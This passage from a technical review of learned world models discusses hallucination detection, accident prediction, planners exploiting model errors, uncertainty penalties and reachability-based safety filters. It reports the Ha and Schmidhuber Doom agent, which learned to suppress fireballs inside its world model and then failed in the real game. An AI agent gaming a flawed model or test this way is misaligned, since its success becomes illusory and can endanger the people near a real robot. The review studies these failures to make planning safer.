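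In action marginalisation, the prediction barely depends on the action, as with some of the models in the AnyGoal tests. Hansen and Wang check for this by shuffling the recorded actions among examples. They count a model as ignoring actions if shuffling raises its prediction error by less than 10%.

Scene divergence means that an impossible event enters a rollout. In the video game Pong, for instance, the ball may jump back into play after a player has scored. Small errors build up in any long rollout, but Hansen and Wang report that scene divergence is most common in states that the training data cover poorly.

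### Three warning signals

Hansen and Wang propose three signals that need no extra training and no knowledge of the correct answer. The first is the round-trip error. The decoder turns a predicted latent state $\hat{z}$ into an image, the encoder converts that image back, and the signal measures how far the result has moved:

$$u_r = \lVert \hat{z} - \mathrm{enc}(\mathrm{dec}(\hat{z})) \rVert$$

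The other two signals depend on how this model makes predictions. It starts from random noise and removes the noise over several steps, estimating the finished latent state at each one. Flow instability, $u_f$, measures how much that estimate still changes during the second half of these steps. Seed variance, $u_s$, measures how much predictions from different starting noise differ, given the same past and action. All three signals rise when a lot is moving in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divide each one by the average change in the latent state per time step.

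They checked the signals on 9,000 new sequences from the 200 training tasks. Each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with rollout error, where 1 would mean the signal ranked the sequences exactly by error. They also tested how well each signal separated tasks with a given kind of hallucination from tasks without it. In the table, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Ignored actions | Diverging scenes |
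|---|---|---|
| Round-trip error | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Seed variance | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion in the scene | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours in the data | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames | 0.596 | 0.534 |

The amount of motion identifies diverging scenes nearly as well as the proposed signals, so the high scores in that column are less impressive than they look. The number of frames barely helps identify them, which suggests that hours of video are a poor measure of coverage. Distance to the nearest examples measures coverage more directly, but it also does worse than the model's own signals. Either distance is a crude measure of coverage, or some hallucinations have a cause other than poor coverage.

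The signals can also be misleading. The round-trip error starts from the model's own prediction without checking it against the camera image. If the encoder perfectly replaced an unknown maze with a familiar one, the round trip could reproduce the familiar maze and the error would stay low. In practice, the error averaged about 3.9 on the unseen tasks and 1.3 on a sample of familiar ones, so the substitutions were evidently not perfect. Seed variance has a different weakness, because predictions can also disagree when the outcome is random, as with a coin toss.

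### Closing the gaps with new data

If thin coverage causes hallucination, better coverage should reduce it. Hansen and Wang first changed only how often the model trained on each recording, weighting all tasks equally instead of all frames equally. All three warning signals fell, the model became more sensitive to actions, and rollouts improved by 0.88 decibels. Decibels measure how closely a predicted picture matches the real one, and a gain of 10 decibels cuts the squared error to a tenth.

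On the ten unseen tasks, the encoder and decoder scored about 17 decibels when they reproduced an image, compared with about 39 on familiar tasks, so their squared error was roughly 150 times as large. Hansen and Wang then collected 50 trajectories per task in several ways, trained the model further on each set, and used it for planning. The planning score runs from 0 to 1, and random actions get 0.118.

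| Extra data for the unseen tasks | Image quality (decibels) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 | 0.276 |
| Agent does nothing | 34.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 35.8 | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen to raise the round-trip error | 36.1 | 0.325 |
| Expert play | 35.9 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 37.1 | 0.362 |
| All of these combined | 37.9 | 0.390 |

Fifty recorded trajectories were enough to correct the model's images of a new place, whatever the agent did in the recordings. Planning improved only when the recordings showed useful actions, and recordings of an idle or random agent made it worse than adding no data. The scores come from three episodes per task, so small differences mean little, but the pattern suggests that the data must cover the consequences of the actions a planner will consider, because a model can reproduce a new place almost perfectly without having learned what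 happens when the agent acts there.

Using the warning signal to choose actions recovered about 90% of the score from expert or human play. The method steers the agent towards whatever the model predicts least accurately, which is harmless in a simulator but could be dangerous with a real robot.

Training on broader data seems to reduce perceptual hallucination, even without new recordings from the task. Hansen and Wang tried an encoder and decoder from Wan 2.1, a video generator trained on far more material. They reproduced the unseen tasks as well as the familiar ones, at about 36.5 decibels for both. However, all of these tasks were simulated, and Hansen and Wang leave open whether their findings hold for much larger models or for real robots.

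### Accidents that turn back into routine

Larger models have trained on far more video, but most of it shows people doing things successfully. In *Dreaming in Distribution*, Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models can continue a scene that is about to go wrong. They collected 1,487 clips of real mishaps, such as falls, spills and cooking errors, and marked the moment when each accident became unavoidable. Two people who independently marked 100 of the clips differed by an average of 0.03 seconds. The video generators received only the footage from before the marked moment and had to produce what came next.

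Without guidance, the generators usually turned the scene back towards routine activity. In one clip, the real video showed someone falling over backwards, but the unguided continuation showed ordinary movements beside a table.

The researchers then added a written warning from a vision-language model, which was given the same early footage but not the ending. The warning covered whether an accident was imminent, what was about to fail and what would follow. Human reviewers compared the generated clips with the real ones for a subset of the dataset. The table gives the share of clips that showed the same event as the recording, excluding those the reviewers could not decide on.

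| Video generator | No warning | With the written warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wan-2.7 | 14.0% | 62.2% |
| Cosmos3-Super | 10.0% | 16.2% |
| PixVerse | 8.3% | 9.3% |
| Wan-VACE | 6.8% | 19.4% |

The warning helped every generator, but only Wan-2.7 showed the right event in more than half of its clips, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 78%. The warning also reduced the share of Wan-VACE clips that reviewers found physically realistic, from 21% to 8%. Apparently, Wan-VACE could start to depict a fall, but not convincingly.

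Peddi and colleagues ran two of the generators on the whole dataset and had an AI judge rate the results. The best of the written forecasts raised the rate of matching events from 3.0% to 7.7% for Cosmos3-Super and from 4.7% to 7.5% for Wan-VACE. These percentages are much less reliable than those from human raters. When the judge rated Wan-2.7 with the warning, it found a matching event in only 13% of clips, and its verdicts agreed with human verdicts barely more often than chance.

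A system that learns to produce likely continuations understandably drifts to routine, because most people who run along a pavement don't fall. But these accidents were already unavoidable, so the visible evidence should have outweighed the usual pattern. Some generators also had little evidence to use. Cosmos3-Super, for example, bases its continuation on the last five frames, about a fifth of a second, which may be too short to show that someone is losing their balance.

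Peddi and colleagues call the clips out-of-distribution because they depart from everyday routine. They do not claim that such events are absent from the training data, which the developers have not disclosed. Videos of people falling over are common online, and some of these clips may have been in the training sets. The experiment therefore shows a bias against unusual events, but it does not show how the generators would handle events absent from their training data.

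The language model often recognised the coming accident from footage that the generator continued as routine, which gives some support to the idea that verbal knowledge can help a world model predict hazards. The warning would help a planner only if it changed the planner's choice of action, and these generators did not take an agent's actions as input.

### Nearly identical scenes with opposite futures

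A generator could produce an accident for the right reason or because it tends to produce accidents in scenes of that type, and a single video cannot show which. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses pairs of starting images that look almost the same but should lead to opposite outcomes. In one simulated pair, a 20-centimetre cube rests near the edge of a desk. In one image its centre of mass is 2.9 centimetres inside the edge, so the cube stays put, and in the other it is 2.9 centimetres past the edge, so the cube falls.

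Luo and colleagues tested 11 video models on 150 simulated and 150 real-world pairs of images. The tasks included balls and pipes, seesaws, dominoes and stacks of books. To solve a pair, a model had to produce the correct outcome for both images, so random guessing would solve 25%. No model solved more than 5.3% of the simulated pairs. Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 did best on the real-world pairs, solving 31.3%, and only one other model beat chance.

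A model can score below chance if it has a favourite outcome. Suppose it makes the cube fall with probability $p$ in both images, whatever the cube's position, and each video is a separate draw. It solves the pair only if the cube falls in one particular video and stays in the other, so its expected score is

$$p(1-p)$$

This score is highest, at 25%, when $p$ is one half. It drops to about 5% if the model makes the cube fall 95% of the time, and to zero if the cube always falls. Random guessing does better because it produces different outcomes for half of the pairs.

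Among pairs with clear outcomes, the models showed the same result for both images in 89% of simulated pairs and 72% of real-world ones. The scoring lowered the results further, because it counted a pair as unsolved if two AI judges disagreed about either video or found one unclear. For example, Gemini Omni Flash solved 8 of its 150 simulated pairs, showed the same outcome twice in 100 and reversed the two outcomes in 4. The judges disagreed or were undecided on the other 38.

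Luo and colleagues also moved the objects in equal steps on either side of the tipping point, because missing a difference of a few millimetres might be excusable. A model that had detected the relevant detail would change its prediction mainly at the step that crosses the tipping point. None of the 11 models did so reliably. The team also tested three of the models on longer series of positions, and their predictions hardly changed even when the object was far from the tipping point.

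The starting images contained the necessary information. Gemini 4 Argon, a model that takes in images and answers in text, solved 87.3% of the real-world pairs from them. When it first wrote code to measure the image, it solved 93.3%, and in the longer series it was right more than 99% of the time. Adding a physics simulator to the measurements changed the answer in only 4 of 761 cases.

The video models had more trouble deciding what would happen than drawing it. When the prompt stated the outcome, Gemini Omni Flash's average over both kinds of pair rose from 18.3% to 73.7%. Peddi and colleagues found a similar effect with written warnings, but their language model had to forecast the accident, whereas Luo and colleagues supplied the answer.

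One limit of the test is that 241 of its 300 "real-world" images were edited photographs or staged synthetic stills. When Luo and colleagues checked the AI judge against people, it gave the same label for 79% of videos, too high a rate for its errors to explain such a large gap. The scenes mostly involve rigid objects and a single deciding factor, and all 11 models generate video, so the results may not carry over to planners that predict latent states. Still, many accidents depend on thresholds like these. Whether the delivery robot slides on the wet ramp depends on a margin of 0.026, which a model that tends to predict the same outcome for ramps would miss.

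Thin data could explain part of the failure. Ordinary video contains few shots of an object resting past its tipping point, because such an object falls at once. But larger models and models trained specifically on physical scenes did little better. The small version of Nvidia's Cosmos3 scored 10.7% on average, and the large version scored 13.7%. More video does not seem to be enough unless training forces the model to extract the detail that determines the outcome.

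### Failures in simple worlds

The case against coverage as the only explanation is stronger in environments simple enough that a model should be able to learn them completely. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested DreamerV3, LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2 (an agent that learns latent dynamics together with estimates of future reward) on swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching with a two-jointed arm. Three to six numbers describe the complete state of each task.

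Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider had each model predict many steps ahead, then compared the predicted latent state with the one its encoder produced from what really happened. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could solve tasks even though their predictions became inaccurate within a few steps. To find out how, the researchers removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that estimate reward and choose actions, and planned with its dynamics model alone. The version trained on images then did far worse on the pendulum and cart tasks, because the removed parts had been compensating for a poor dynamics model.

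Versions that received the true state generally predicted much better than versions trained on images of the same task. A major reason was that the image-based models estimated speed badly. The comparison shows that a model's input matters a great deal, but it does not rule out gaps in training data as another cause of error, because DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 collect their own training data and the tests used random movements that a skilled agent may rarely make. The comparison also means that an agent's success at its task is weak evidence that its rollouts would reveal a hazard.

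Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and list incomplete data as one source of error, along with hidden parts of the scene, model bias and unsuitable training objectives. They point out that a model that predicts reward can treat two situations as equivalent even when they differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely. More data from both situations would not necessarily help, because the training objective does not require the model to distinguish them.

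### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A model can predict very accurately and still be unprepared for new situations. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting stars. It predicted positions almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.9999) in solar systems that were not in its training data.

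Newton's law of gravity generates all of these orbits. It gives the force between a star and a planet as

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. To find out whether the model had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict the force itself. A model that already represented gravity should have needed few examples. Its predictions were poor, however, and when the researchers searched for the formula that best described them, they found a different one for each of five sets of solar systems. For one set the formula was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which distance plays no part. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

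Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaved as if it had learned separate shortcuts for separate tasks. They found something similar in the board game Othello. Models that nearly always suggested legal moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly, yet the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The models had kept enough information for the task they were trained on but lost other information about the position.

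This matters for extrapolation because a shortcut works only while the conditions it depends on hold. A planet circling one star follows an ellipse, so a model can predict its path very well by continuing the ellipse. If a second star passes nearby, the path is no longer an ellipse. A model that has learned how force depends on mass and distance can add the second star's pull, but one that has learned only the shape of past orbits cannot.

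Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that design choices caused the failure and that a transformer can learn the force. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own code, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together, and it never did so accurately. Liu and colleagues instead entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the past positions during training so that the model would learn to handle its own small errors.

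The model now predicted orbits well, but it still had not learned Newton's law. When it could use the previous 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When Liu and colleagues restricted it to two positions, the force became the better encoded of the two, at about 0.999. The reason is visible in the equation for a short step of length $\Delta t$:

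$$\vec{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_t - \vec{r}_{t-1} + \vec{a}_t\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the acceleration due to gravity. Two positions are too few to fit the ellipse, so the model has to compute the acceleration. With 100 positions, it can fit the ellipse instead.

Both versions learned from the same kind of orbits, so differences in their training data do not explain why one represented forces and the other ellipses. The version that represented ellipses had the longer memory and made smaller errors on ordinary orbits, so developers who chose between the two by average accuracy would pick it.

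The reply does not fully answer Vafa and colleagues, because Liu and colleagues showed that one can read the force from the network's internal activity, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network used that kind of information when it learned a new task. The repair also depended on knowing that two positions are enough to determine an orbit, and nobody has an equally simple rule for a kitchen or a busy street. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based model will work better in situations outside its training data, but they did not test this.

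## Does searching for the best plan make prediction errors more dangerous?

Searching for the best plan usually makes prediction errors more dangerous. A planner carries out the plan with the best predicted outcome, and a plan can rank first either because it is good or because the world model overestimates it. The more plans the planner compares, the more likely it is that one of them scores well because of a large error. Researchers call this model exploitation, although it can result from simply searching for the highest score, without any intent to cheat.

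Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and the model's scoring errors are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one point. The planner picks the plan with the highest score, which here is the one with the most favourable error. On average, that plan will look about 3.2 points better than it is. With only 10 plans, the gap would be about 1.5 points.

### A thousand candidate plans

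Now suppose a delivery robot compares 1,000 routes, and 50 of them are dangerous shortcuts that look faster than any safe route. The world model recognises the danger in each shortcut 98% of the time, and its mistakes on different shortcuts are independent. The chance that at least one shortcut passes as safe is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

The planner will then choose that shortcut because it looks fastest. If the robot instead picked one route at random and used the model only to decide whether to reject it, it would take a dangerous shortcut about once in 1,000 trips (5% × 2%).

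If 5% of the candidates are always dangerous, the risk grows quickly with the size of the search:

| Candidate plans | Dangerous shortcuts | Chance that at least one passes as safe |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2% |
| 100 | 5 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 64% |
| 4,000 | 200 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 500 | Over 99.9% |

RoboJEPA's planner samples 4,096 plans in one round. To reduce the risk for 1,000 plans to 1%, the model would have to detect each danger about 99.98% of the time.

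Real mistakes are rarely independent. If all 50 shortcuts cross the same wet ramp, the model may predict the danger in all of them or in none, and the risk stays at 2% however many plans the planner tries. If they cross ten different ramps, five shortcuts to each, the risk is $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or 18%. But checking the chosen plan again with the same model will not reveal shared mistakes.

The danger also depends on the search method. In the cross-entropy method, if a prediction error gives a plan one of the best scores in a round, the next round searches more closely around that plan, where the model may make the same error.

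A more powerful search does not always exploit the model's errors more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners on a simulated navigation task, including one that improves its plans by following gradients. All of them overestimated reward, by 2.05 to 2.19 points with 10-step plans and 2.41 to 2.56 points with 30-step plans. The gradient method used alone overestimated the most on longer plans, but a version combined with random sampling showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling alone did. Some overestimation was expected because every planner used the same deliberately generous estimate of future reward.

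Engineers can measure how much a planner contributes to failures by testing several planners with the same model. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) defines model error as the lowest failure rate that any planner could achieve with a given model, scoring rule and computing budget, and counts any failures above that rate as search error. If one planner fails 40% of the time and another fails 25%, at least 15 percentage points of the first planner's failure rate are search error.

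### The game agent that put out fireballs

The best-known case of model exploitation is an agent that Ha and Schmidhuber trained inside its own world model in 2018. In the game, based on *Doom*, the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 rounds of random play and trained a world model on them. An evolutionary algorithm then searched for a policy that survived as long as possible inside the model. Like a search over plans, this search over policies favoured whatever scored best.

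In early experiments, the algorithm found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing any fireballs in some rollouts. If a fireball began to form, the agent could move in a way that made the fireball vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. The policy also received the world model's internal state as an input, which made such flaws in the model easier to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber tried to make the flaws harder to exploit by raising the model's "temperature", which makes its predictions more random. The table gives the average number of time steps the agent survived, out of a maximum of 2,100.

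| Temperature | Inside the world model | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A policy that moved at random survived 210 steps in the real game, slightly longer than the agent that had scored almost perfectly in its world model. At a temperature of 0.10, the model's monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so it scored well without any clever exploit and had no chance to practise dodging fireballs. More randomness brought the fireballs back and made exploits less reliable, but too much made the game too hard to learn. Ha and Schmidhuber found the best setting by testing policies in the real game, which is a poor option when a failed test could injure someone.

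### Errors that grow along a rollout

Prediction errors can also ruin a plan that wasn't chosen by a search, because they compound along a rollout. Zidan and colleagues list compounding errors among the field's persistent challenges. If a model puts at most 1% of the probability on the wrong next states at each step, the guaranteed overlap between its predicted distribution and the true one falls from 95% after five steps to 37% after 100.

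A result called the simulation lemma limits how far such errors can distort the estimated value of a policy. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the original bound as

$$\left|V^{\pi}_s - \hat{V}^{\pi}_s\right| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\pi$ is the policy and $s$ is the starting state.
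- $V^{\pi}_s$ is the expected total reward in the real environment, with later rewards discounted, and $\hat{V}^{\pi}_s$ is the same quantity in the model.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. A reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that matter, known as the effective horizon.
- $\epsilon_R$ is the model's largest error in the expected reward for one step, where rewards range from 0 to 1.
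- $\epsilon_T$ is its largest error in the probabilities of the next state, found by adding up the absolute differences over all possible next states. A value of 0.02 means that 1% of the probability is in the wrong place.

The first term grows in proportion to the horizon, but the second grows roughly with its square. With perfect reward predictions and $\epsilon_T = 0.02$, the bound allows the value estimate to be wrong by up to 0.9 out of a possible 10 at an effective horizon of 10 steps. At 100 steps, it allows an error of up to 99 out of a possible 100, which makes it almost useless. Lobel and Parr show that the original lemma overcounts, because its proof lets the total misplaced probability exceed 1. Their bound, the tightest possible under the same conditions, limits the error to 0.83 at 10 steps and 49.7 at 100.

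These bounds apply to a policy fixed in advance. If the agent picks the policy that looks best in the model, the possible loss doubles, because the model's estimate may be too low for the best policy and too high for the one the agent picks.

The lemma is least helpful for unfamiliar hazards, because $\epsilon_T$ is the model's largest error anywhere, including in states that never appear in the training data. If a model is accurate on average but completely wrong about a wet ramp, its $\epsilon_T$ is close to the maximum of 2, and the bound guarantees almost nothing.

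A more accurate model does not remove the problem entirely either. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model $\hat{T}$ of the true dynamics $T$ exploitable if there are two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order:

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat{T}}(\pi') > J_{\hat{T}}(\pi)$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward. The paper proves that such a pair exists whenever the agent can vary its action probabilities continuously, unless the policies rank in the same order in the model as in reality, or all have the same value in one of the two. If the rankings differ, some small change to a policy must raise its value in the model and lower its value in reality. This holds even among nearly optimal policies, though the proof covers only environments with finitely many states and actions.

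Many of these reversals may be too small to matter. The paper therefore also works out how far ahead an agent can plan without a reversal in which both gaps exceed a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A simple sufficient condition is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} < \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}}$$

where $\delta$ is the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. If $\delta$ is 1% and the tolerance is one step's full reward, the safe horizon is about 10 steps. A model 100 times as accurate extends it only to about 100 steps.

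### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Designers can reduce exploitation by making the agent pessimistic about whatever its model predicts poorly. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, established this approach for agents that learn from recordings alone. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the predicted reward $r$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$ with

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

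where $u$ estimates the model's error and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The policy then trains inside the model on these reduced rewards. If $u$ is never smaller than the true error and $\lambda$ is large enough, a policy's penalised score in the model is never higher than its expected reward in the real environment. The score becomes a minimum that the designer can count on. The trained policy $\hat{\pi}$ then satisfies

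$$\eta(\hat{\pi}) \ge \max_{\pi}\left[\eta(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\right]$$

where $\eta$ is real expected reward and $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the discounted total of $u$ along the policy's rollouts. In other words, the trained policy does at least as well as any alternative minus twice that alternative's expected penalty.

The guarantee requires an error estimate that is never too low, and such an estimate is hardest to obtain where data are missing. In practice, Yu and colleagues trained several networks and used the largest spread that any of them predicted. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they tuned $\lambda$ by hand.

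The penalty still worked well in simulation, even on tasks that required new behaviour. In one test, the recordings showed a simulated cheetah running, but the policy had to learn to jump as well. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 on the new task. A policy trained with the penalty scored 4,017, and one trained without it scored 2,971. In another test, a simulated ant had to run at a new angle, and the penalty raised its score from 14 to 2,531.

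*MOReL* (2020) uses a stricter rule than MOPO's gradual penalty, which allows a few risky steps if the reward is high enough. It trains four models and treats a state and action as unknown if the models' predictions differ by more than a set threshold. The first time a rollout reaches an unknown situation, it enters a state called HALT and receives a large negative reward at every later step.

### Robots that stay near their data

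Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, added a similar penalty to the planner of DINO-WM, one of the latent models in the AnyGoal tests. They trained a variational autoencoder to reproduce latent states from the training images. It reproduces unfamiliar states less accurately, so its error can serve as a measure of novelty. The cost of a plan becomes

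$$L = L_g + w\sum_i L_r^{z_i}$$

where $L_g$ is the distance between the final predicted state and the goal, $L_r^{z_i}$ is the autoencoder's error on predicted state $z_i$, and $w$ is a weight.

In simulation, the penalty reduced the final distance from the goal by 7% for pushing small particles, 27% for pushing a rope and 42% for moving a cloth. These are averages over only five scenes per task, using the penalty weight that worked best for each. For the cloth, the distance was 9.2 without the penalty, 5.4 at a weight of 0.25 and 8.2 at 0.375, so some of the improvement may be luck.

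The penalty can also miss some prediction errors, because the autoencoder measures how familiar the predicted state looks without taking into account the action that led to it. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot will stay upright on a wet ramp, the predicted state may look ordinary and receive almost no penalty.

On legged robots, the size of the penalty makes a large difference. In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, to walk using five prediction networks and a penalty for disagreement between them, with $\lambda$ setting the size of the penalty. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or less, the policy scored well inside the world model but often collided or failed to walk when tested outside it. With $\lambda$ at 2 or more, the robot often stood still, while a value of 1 worked. The team also trained a policy on about an hour of recordings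 from the physical robot and showed the robot walking in a video, but did not report a success rate.

*Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a real Franka arm could open a lunchbox with a cloth lid from starting positions that its policy had not practised. The policy alone succeeded in 40% of 120 trials. The researchers then added a monitor that detected a loss of progress and a planner that searched a world model for a short correction. The search started from the policy's proposed action and varied it mainly in the ways that the recorded actions varied. With these additions, the arm succeeded in 60% of 50 trials.

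That comparison does not show how much of the gain came from staying near the data, because the policy alone had no planner. In a simulated test that isolates this better, average success on four tasks fell from 80.9% to 76.2% when the team replaced the data-based variations with generic smooth ones.

Staying near the data did not fully prevent exploitation. Across 3,000 simulated trials, the system rescued 369 attempts that would have failed but spoiled 102 that would have succeeded. In one task, the world model wrongly predicted that grasps of a thin wine bottle would succeed, and the robot sometimes knocked the bottle over. Crosby and colleagues conclude that the planner can still exploit errors that build up along a rollout.

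### A familiar plan can still be dangerous

Steering a planner away from uncertain predictions does not always make it safer. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) simulated a robot crossing a 10-metre-square arena with eight fixed obstacles and four moving ones. Without a penalty, the robot collided in 26% of runs. Penalising the model's uncertainty raised this to 34%, apparently because the most predictable routes sometimes ran close to obstacles. A penalty for passing near obstacles, based on a laser distance sensor, cut collisions to 1%.

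With 200 runs per setting, part of the eight-point rise could be due to chance, but the uncertainty penalty clearly did not protect as well as the distance penalty did. Wang expects uncertainty penalties to work better when the robot can observe everything relevant and its surroundings change smoothly.

Uncertainty estimates are more useful when they widen the margin around a known danger. *EMPIRIC* (2026) describes a robot-planning agent that writes its own simulator and tracks its prediction errors. In a task where balloons could burst against the ceiling, the agent rejected a plan with little clearance because of its past errors in predicting the balloons' peak height. A version without explicit uncertainty accepted a predicted clearance of 15 millimetres, although earlier balloons had risen above their predicted heights by more than that. The full system succeeded in all five runs and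 the other version in three.

Pessimism also affects only what the agent chooses to do. It can keep a delivery robot off a 35° ramp that it has never driven on, even if the model cannot predict what would happen there. It does not help the robot anticipate a hazard that its own actions don't cause, such as a pallet falling from a shelf in a familiar aisle. Before the pallet moves, the aisle looks like the training data, so the penalty is low. Once the pallet is falling, every plan starts from an unfamiliar state. If the uncertainty is equally high for all of them, subtracting $\lambda u$ lowers every score by the same amount, so the ranking of the plans stays the same.

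In such an emergency, pessimism can rule out the best escape. Suppose staying in the aisle means a collision with a predicted cost of 50, while driving onto an unfamiliar loading ramp has a predicted cost of 5 plus an uncertainty penalty of 60. The planner stays in the aisle because 50 is less than 65. Jing and Boularias acknowledge that their method is biased against unseen states. MOReL's rule is harsher because it treats the ramp as a permanent failure.

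MOReL's own guarantee reflects this drawback, because it is weaker the sooner the best policy would reach an unknown situation. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, total reward can range from −100 to 100. If the best policy first reaches an unknown situation after 500 steps, this part of the guarantee allows a shortfall of 1.3 in total reward. If it does so after 10 steps, the allowed shortfall is 181, and in an emergency the robot may have fewer than 10 steps. Engineers can make some emergency manoeuvres familiar to the model by recording them on a test track, but only those they have thought of beforehand.

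## Can an agent tell when its world model no longer applies?

An agent that cannot predict a particular hazard may still avoid it by detecting that its present situation, or one it predicts, is unlike its training data. Detection is less demanding than predicting the hazard, but it has to work exactly where the world model is wrong. Planners that penalise uncertainty also depend on it.

### Finding the point of no return

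A safety filter lets an agent act freely until its next action would make failure unavoidable, and then takes over. Engineers find that point with reachability analysis, a method from control theory. They define the failure states, such as a robot having driven off a loading dock, and work backwards to find every state from which the robot will fail whatever it does.

Suppose a robot is heading for the edge of a dock at 2 metres per second, with no room to turn. On a dry floor, with a friction coefficient of 0.6, it needs about 0.34 metres to stop, so at 0.2 metres from the edge it can no longer avoid falling. On a wet floor, with a coefficient of 0.15, it needs 1.36 metres, so a filter based only on dry floors would brake about a metre too late.

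The analysis gives every latent state $z$ a safety value $V$:

$$V(z_t) = \min\left\{\ell(z_t),\; \max_a V(\hat{z}_{t+1})\right\}$$

Here $\ell$ is a safety margin that is negative in failure states, and $\hat{z}_{t+1}$ is the state the world model predicts after action $a$. The value is the smallest margin the agent will encounter if it always takes the safest action. If the margins along the safest route are 0.5, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.6, the value is −0.1 and failure is unavoidable. If a planner added up rewards instead, the good last step might offset the failure.

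*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) applies this method to world models that work from camera images. Spilling sweets from a bag is hard to define with an equation but easy to label in images, so the researchers trained a classifier on such labels to supply $\ell$. They then used rollouts to learn $V$ and a fallback policy that takes the safest action. At each step, the filter predicts the state that the robot's next action would lead to. If that state's value is above a small threshold, the robot goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over. The filter has to intervene early, because once the robot has yanked up the bottom of an open bag, slowing down will not keep the sweets in.

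### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

Because the filter learns from the world model's rollouts, it inherits the model's mistakes. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that must stay out of two areas, one of which it never enters in the training data. When a rollout takes the car into that area, the car suddenly jumps to a safe place, so the filter learns that driving into the area is safe.

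Checking whether the predicted state looks familiar does not solve this, because the car has jumped to an ordinary place. In one test where the training data contained no failures, a filter that checked only the familiarity of predicted states classified 44% of the unsafe states as safe.

The solution in Seo and colleagues' system, UNISafe, is to measure uncertainty about the step from one state to the next, which reduced that figure to 5%. UNISafe uses an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights. Each network predicts a probability distribution $p_k$ for the next latent state, and their disagreement is

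$$u = H\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

where $K$ is the number of networks and the entropy $H$ measures how spread out a distribution is. Suppose two networks predict whether a glass will tip over. If both give it a 50% chance, their average is no more spread out than either prediction, so $u$ is zero. If one is certain that the glass will tip and the other is certain that it will stand, the average is again 50%, but now $u$ is large. The subtraction separates epistemic uncertainty from ordinary randomness.

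UNISafe also needs a threshold $\epsilon$ above which disagreement counts as unfamiliarity. Seo and colleagues set it with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses recordings held back from training. For a robot playing the block game Jenga, they took 30 such recordings. For each one, they found the level that disagreement stayed below in 90% of the steps, and they used the 28th smallest of these levels as the threshold. In a new recording of the same kind, disagreement then has at least a 90% chance of staying below the threshold in at least 90% of the steps. This limits false alarms in familiar conditions, but it does not limit how many unfamiliar dangers the system misses.

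Finally, UNISafe replaces the safety margin with

$$\tilde{\ell} = \min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$$

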